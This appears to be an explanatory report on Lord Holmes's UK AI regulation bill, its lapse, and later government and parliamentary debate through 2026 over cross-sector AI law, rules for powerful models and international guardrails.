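- Lord Young wanted a complete list of regulators and their responsibilities. Lord Holmes repeated the request in his closing speech, after the minister had finished.
- Baroness Kidron asked the government to put the bill's content into the data protection bill then before Parliament.
- Baroness Twycross asked whether the UK was involved in drafting a voluntary AI code with the United States and the EU.
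- Lord Fairfax had raised the suspicion that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had succumbed to regulatory capture by technology companies.

The minister promised an update on copyright "soon". Baroness Stowell opposed the AI Authority but had wanted legislation on copyright. She called the government's approach "unclear and inadequate" after its attempt to broker a voluntary code between AI developers and copyright owners failed.

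### Third reading

At second reading, several peers asked for changes to the bill, but none pursued them in committee. They may have wanted to save time, or seen little point in perfecting a bill that the government opposed. The bill went straight to third reading on 10 May 2024.

The Lords then made one formal change, which Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* records as a "privilege amendment". It did not change any of the bill's policies. Bills that start in the Lords and might involve public money usually receive one to acknowledge that the House of Commons controls taxation and spending, and the Commons later removes it.

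Lord Holmes also argued that without a British law, businesses that wanted certainty would follow the EU's AI Act, and the UK would end up with rules it had not chosen. He thought it illogical that the UK had hosted the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023 and then followed it with only a voluntary code.

Lord Leong, speaking for Labour, saw consensus on the need for "some kind of AI regulation", but said that its purpose, form and extent needed further debate. He said a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation" and set up a regulatory innovation office to speed up decisions. He supported the bill's principles and wished it well in the Commons, but did not promise that Labour would pass it or create an AI Authority. Baroness Twycross had also avoided a commitment in March, saying that Labour remained "open-minded" about the solution.

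Viscount Camrose said that regulators had published their plans and that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum had opened an advice service for innovators, with up to £2 million of government funding. The steering committee promised for spring was still being designed, and he offered an update in the summer. He also mentioned a new criminal offence of creating sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. This fitted his argument that ministers should wait for the right moment and legislate against specific risks rather than pass "blanket legislation".

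The minister did not rule out a wider law later, but said the government did not support the bill. Lord Empey complained again that the UK was losing its lead on AI. The minister was "not sure" he accepted this, and pointed to the summit the UK was about to co-host in Seoul. The Lords then passed the bill without a vote, 13 minutes after proceedings began, and sent it to the Commons, where the government could stop it by not giving it time for debate.

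## What has happened to the bill and its ideas since 2024?

Lord Holmes's bill had been in the House of Commons for two weeks when Parliament closed for the general election of July 2024. The bill lapsed before MPs had debated it, as all bills do if they have not become law by then. In opposition, Labour's speakers had wished the bill well, and Lord Leong had promised urgent binding regulation. Labour won the election, but by December 2026 its government had neither adopted the bill nor introduced an AI bill of its own.

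### The same bill again

Lord Holmes reintroduced the bill, and Parliament published it on 4 March 2025 as HL Bill 76. In February he had published a report on how AI affects eight people. His 2024 speeches had relied on similar examples.

Whittaker reported that the text was the same as in November 2023, so it kept the first version's drafting faults and included none of the changes that peers had asked for. Lord Holmes had some reason not to redraft it, since the Lords had already passed this text and better drafting would not have made up for a lack of government support. But an unchanged bill gave the new government no fresh reason to take it up.

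The second bill did not get beyond first reading, a formality without a debate, according to RPC's *Part 1*, a law firm's guide to UK AI regulation. Parliament's page for the bill lists no later stage. Timing probably hurt its chances. The first bill had come near the top of the ballot, but Lord Holmes introduced the second almost eight months into the session, long after the ballot. Although the session was unusually long, the bill went more than a year without a second reading and lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026.

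There was no sign of a third bill by early December 2026. In February of that year, Holmes (2026) called for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill" in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, and still directed readers to the 2023 version for the details.

He also tried to add AI provisions to government bills. On 3 June 2026 he asked about including an overarching AI framework in the Sporting Events Bill. The reply, Twycross (2026), came from a minister who had argued as an opposition spokesperson in the 2024 debate that legislation could not be premature. Westminster Brief's *Lord Holmes of Richmond* lists AI amendments that he moved to the Financial Services and Markets Bill in July. Government bills get the debating time that his own bill lacked, but each covers a single field, so a successful amendment would have extended the sector-by-sector approach that he opposes.

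### Labour's promise of an AI law

In July 2024 the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament and announces the government's main bills, included a promise to legislate on AI. Laird, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, expected this to mean safety checks on the large models that underlie specific applications, and thought the previous government's sector-by-sector approach would probably continue.

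Labour's promise was therefore much narrower than Lord Holmes's bill. It concerned only the few companies that develop the most powerful models, while his bill would have applied to any business that used AI, including a shop that screens CVs with software.

Ministers repeated the promise for about a year. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) records Lord Holmes asking in April 2025 whether they planned a cross-sector law that year. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, replied that the government remained committed to AI legislation and was still refining its proposals. In July, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that the government was preparing a consultation, which Lord Holmes said he had hoped to read that summer.

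By November the promise had weakened. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) reports that Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, told the Lords she could not confirm the timing of any such bill. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records Lord Holmes saying in the same exchange that the previous government's position had been largely "wait and see", and "so it is with this Government".

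Hersey (2026), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in January that it was no longer clear whether there would be an AI bill. He reported that a parliamentary committee had just heard that two private members' bills in the Lords could be the basis for such a bill. Lord Holmes's bill was probably one of them.

Ministers instead wrote to 19 regulators that month, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe AI-powered innovation. The Conservatives had used the same method two years earlier, when they asked several regulators for their AI plans. The new letters differed in emphasis, asking how regulators would help businesses use AI.

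The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 confirmed the change of policy. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) counted 37 planned bills and found no mention of further AI regulation. The most relevant was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let ministers set up regulatory sandboxes across the economy. The AI sandboxes are meant for sectors "where existing regulatory frameworks currently slow innovation", according to the official briefing notes quoted by Lewis Silkin (2026).

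Lord Holmes's bill also included sandboxes, so in a sense the government had adopted one of his ideas. But his clause gave nobody the power to suspend a law. The government's version, as RPC explains, would let ministers relax existing rules temporarily and under strict controls. That makes it more useful to a firm whose product is currently illegal, and riskier for the people the firm tests the product on.

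Lord Clement-Jones objected that, according to the briefing notes, a successful trial could lead to the permanent removal of the law in question. He feared a "Henry VIII power grab", meaning a power for ministers to change Acts of Parliament by regulation. The government had not yet published the bill's text, so he was criticising a stated intention. Lord Holmes was less well placed to make this complaint, because the Lords committee on delegated powers had criticised his own bill for letting ministers rewrite much of it.

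### The debate of 4 June 2026

Three weeks after the King's Speech, Lord Holmes secured an hour's debate on the case for a cross-sector AI bill, in the form of a "question for short debate", which ends without a vote. The House of Lords Library wrote an article for the debate, *AI regulation in the UK*, subtitled "Debate on the need for cross-sector legislation". Unlike the Library's earlier briefing, the article had no bill to compare with government policy, because the debate was on Lord Holmes's question to ministers.

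Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces the debate, in which eighteen people spoke, most for about two minutes. Lord Holmes answered his own question with "yes" and used his eight minutes to explain why. He said young people were failing to get shortlisted for jobs without knowing that AI had rejected them, and would have little redress even if they knew. He asked for principles in law, AI responsible officers, labelling and public engagement, all of which were in the 2023 bill.

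Lord Holmes did not mention the AI Authority. He later asked how the government could be consistent without "a guiding mind or horizontal direction", which suggests that he still wanted some central body. But a new regulator had been the least popular part of his bill among Conservatives in 2024, and remained so. Lord Markham, who closed for the Conservatives, thought no single AI regulator could cover business, health, education, defence and the media.

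Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, proposed as a compromise a "relatively short piece of legislation" that would create no new regulator. It would require existing regulators to adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. He wanted the legislation quickly, and warned against repeating the seven years of discussion that he said the *Online Safety Act* had taken.

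This was close to the duty on regulators that his own party had postponed in the white paper. It would have been a smaller law than Lord Holmes's but stronger in one way, because it would have bound the regulators that already have inspectors and powers over companies, not just a new Authority. It would not have helped where no regulator has such powers.

Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, opposed any new cross-sector regulator. (He is not the Lord Young of Cookham who spoke in 2024.) He said that AI was one of the few growing parts of the British economy, and that more red tape would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments. He preferred international rules, which the UK could develop with the United States and write into trade agreements.

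Baroness Stowell had raised a similar objection in 2024. His argument about safety was weaker. The American company Anthropic had given its new model, Claude Mythos, to the government's AI Security Institute for testing, and he took this as proof that AI companies have a commercial incentive to be careful. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, had already drawn the opposite lesson from the same model. Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public because of its dangerous capabilities, but the next developer might decide differently.

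### The minister's answer

Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said that AI is a general-purpose technology, so most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". She argued that sector regulators understand the risks to consumers in their sectors and how established companies and new entrants compete there. She added that the UK already regulates AI through laws such as the *Online Safety Act* and data protection law, some of which apply across sectors.

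The Conservatives had made nearly the same argument in their 2023 white paper. It works well for medical devices and similar products, where the regulator has experts and the power to keep a product off the market. But the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology doesn't settle how it should be regulated. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, concluded from the same fact that cross-sector regulation was bound to come, as it had for electricity, rail and nuclear power.

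Lord Holmes then asked about consistency, and about what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. Baroness Lloyd replied that regulators have different aims, such as protecting consumers or cutting carbon emissions, and that consistency is not always the most important principle. That is a reasonable defence of letting an energy regulator and a financial regulator treat AI differently, but she did not say what would happen to someone whose problem no regulator covers.

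Equality and data protection law apply to hiring software, but recruitment, unlike finance and medicines, has no regulator of its own. The armed forces are another difficult case. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a separate Lords exchange on AI legislation in which a peer asked which body would have ultimate responsibility for regulating AI in autonomous weapons. The minister referred to Ministry of Defence guidance and expert panels but did not name a body. Defence may need its own arrangements, as Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, argued in the June debate, but under the government's approach somebody still has to be responsible for them.

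Lord Harper interrupted to ask why the government had dropped what he described as its original promise of cross-sector legislation. The minister repeated the case for regulating at the point of use. This explained why Labour had not introduced a law like Lord Holmes's, but Labour had never promised one. She did not explain what had happened to the rules Labour had promised for developers of the most powerful models.

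### Rules for developing powerful models

Several peers wanted those rules more than anything in Lord Holmes's bill. Lord Watson said that regulating only at the point of use left a "major regulatory gap", because the most serious risks arise while a company is developing a model. The Bishop of Hereford asked for guardrails at that stage, and Baroness Alexander asked for compulsory testing of high-risk AI before release. She believed the United States had just made such tests compulsory, but the American scheme was voluntary, as Lord Taylor of Warwick said when he asked the minister to go further.

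Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, was worried that a future government could close the AI Security Institute overnight, because it is a unit inside a government department. He had proposed a private member's bill to make the institute an independent body in law, but the bill had not come up in the ballot.

Reviving the 2023 text unchanged would have done very little to meet these peers' demand, which was the main new one of 2026. The text has no separate rules for the most powerful models. It does not require developers to submit a model for testing before release or to report dangerous incidents, and it does not let anyone stop a release. Its closest provisions are the training records and audits in clause 5 and the principle on thorough testing. Lord Holmes had written the bill mainly for people affected by ordinary automated decisions.

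### Two committees call for legislation

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose 12 members come from both Houses and several parties, called for an AI bill. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), followed an inquiry of more than a year, with over 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them. Lord Holmes had designed the AI Authority to provide that coordination.

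The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a much stronger law than Lord Holmes's 2023 bill. It recommended a single independent regulator with the power to impose sanctions (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Some uses of AI would be illegal, other high-risk systems would need approval in advance, and low-risk systems would face lighter requirements. Matching the rules to the risk also addresses a weakness in the 2023 bill, which would have applied the same AI officer requirement to a small shop and a bank.

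The committee also considered liability, which the Conservative government had discussed in 2024 using the example of a biased recruitment tool. It found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It wanted every company in the supply chain to have duties that match its role.

The government's first public statements after the report did not commit it either way. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to a Commons committee on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Five days later, a Foreign Office minister told the Lords that the UK was committed to a context-based approach, in which existing regulators cover most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

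Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the formal reply came on 20 November and emphasised the role of existing regulators. The reply was six days late. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, still complained that no reply had appeared, so the campaigners had probably drafted it before the reply came.

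A second committee, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on the most capable models. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any legal power to get access to a model or to stop one. The committee's case was similar to that of the peers who had asked for rules on development in June, but more detailed.

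### International principles before a British law

Andy Burnham, who was Prime Minister by September 2026, wanted to address the risks from powerful models but sought an international agreement first. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that he told the United Nations that month that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for developing them. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence.

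On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of Commons committees. Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute said it was highly uncertain about this. Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and he feared that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement.

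Burnham's central principle was that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails to support it. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Burnham hopes to agree these guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" while the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

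Lord Holmes's bill also included independent checks, in the form of audits, and openness, as a principle. But Burnham was talking about a handful of developers, and he was not proposing a British law to bind them. Business Quarter reported that, when asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. He accepted that governments might have to act before the G20 summit in November 2027, but the government had no timetable for a bill.

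There is a good argument for this order in the case of the most powerful models, because American and Chinese companies lead their development and a British law could do little about a model trained and used abroad. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd had argued in June for the reverse, that the UK should start with its own principles and build international rules from them. President Trump's opposition strengthens Lord Thomas's case, because an agreement that needs American support may be slow to arrive or weak.

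The argument is much weaker for the uses of AI that Lord Holmes had in mind. Parliament could act without a G20 agreement to require British employers to tell applicants when software has screened them. If ministers wait for the summit, four years will have passed since he first introduced his bill.
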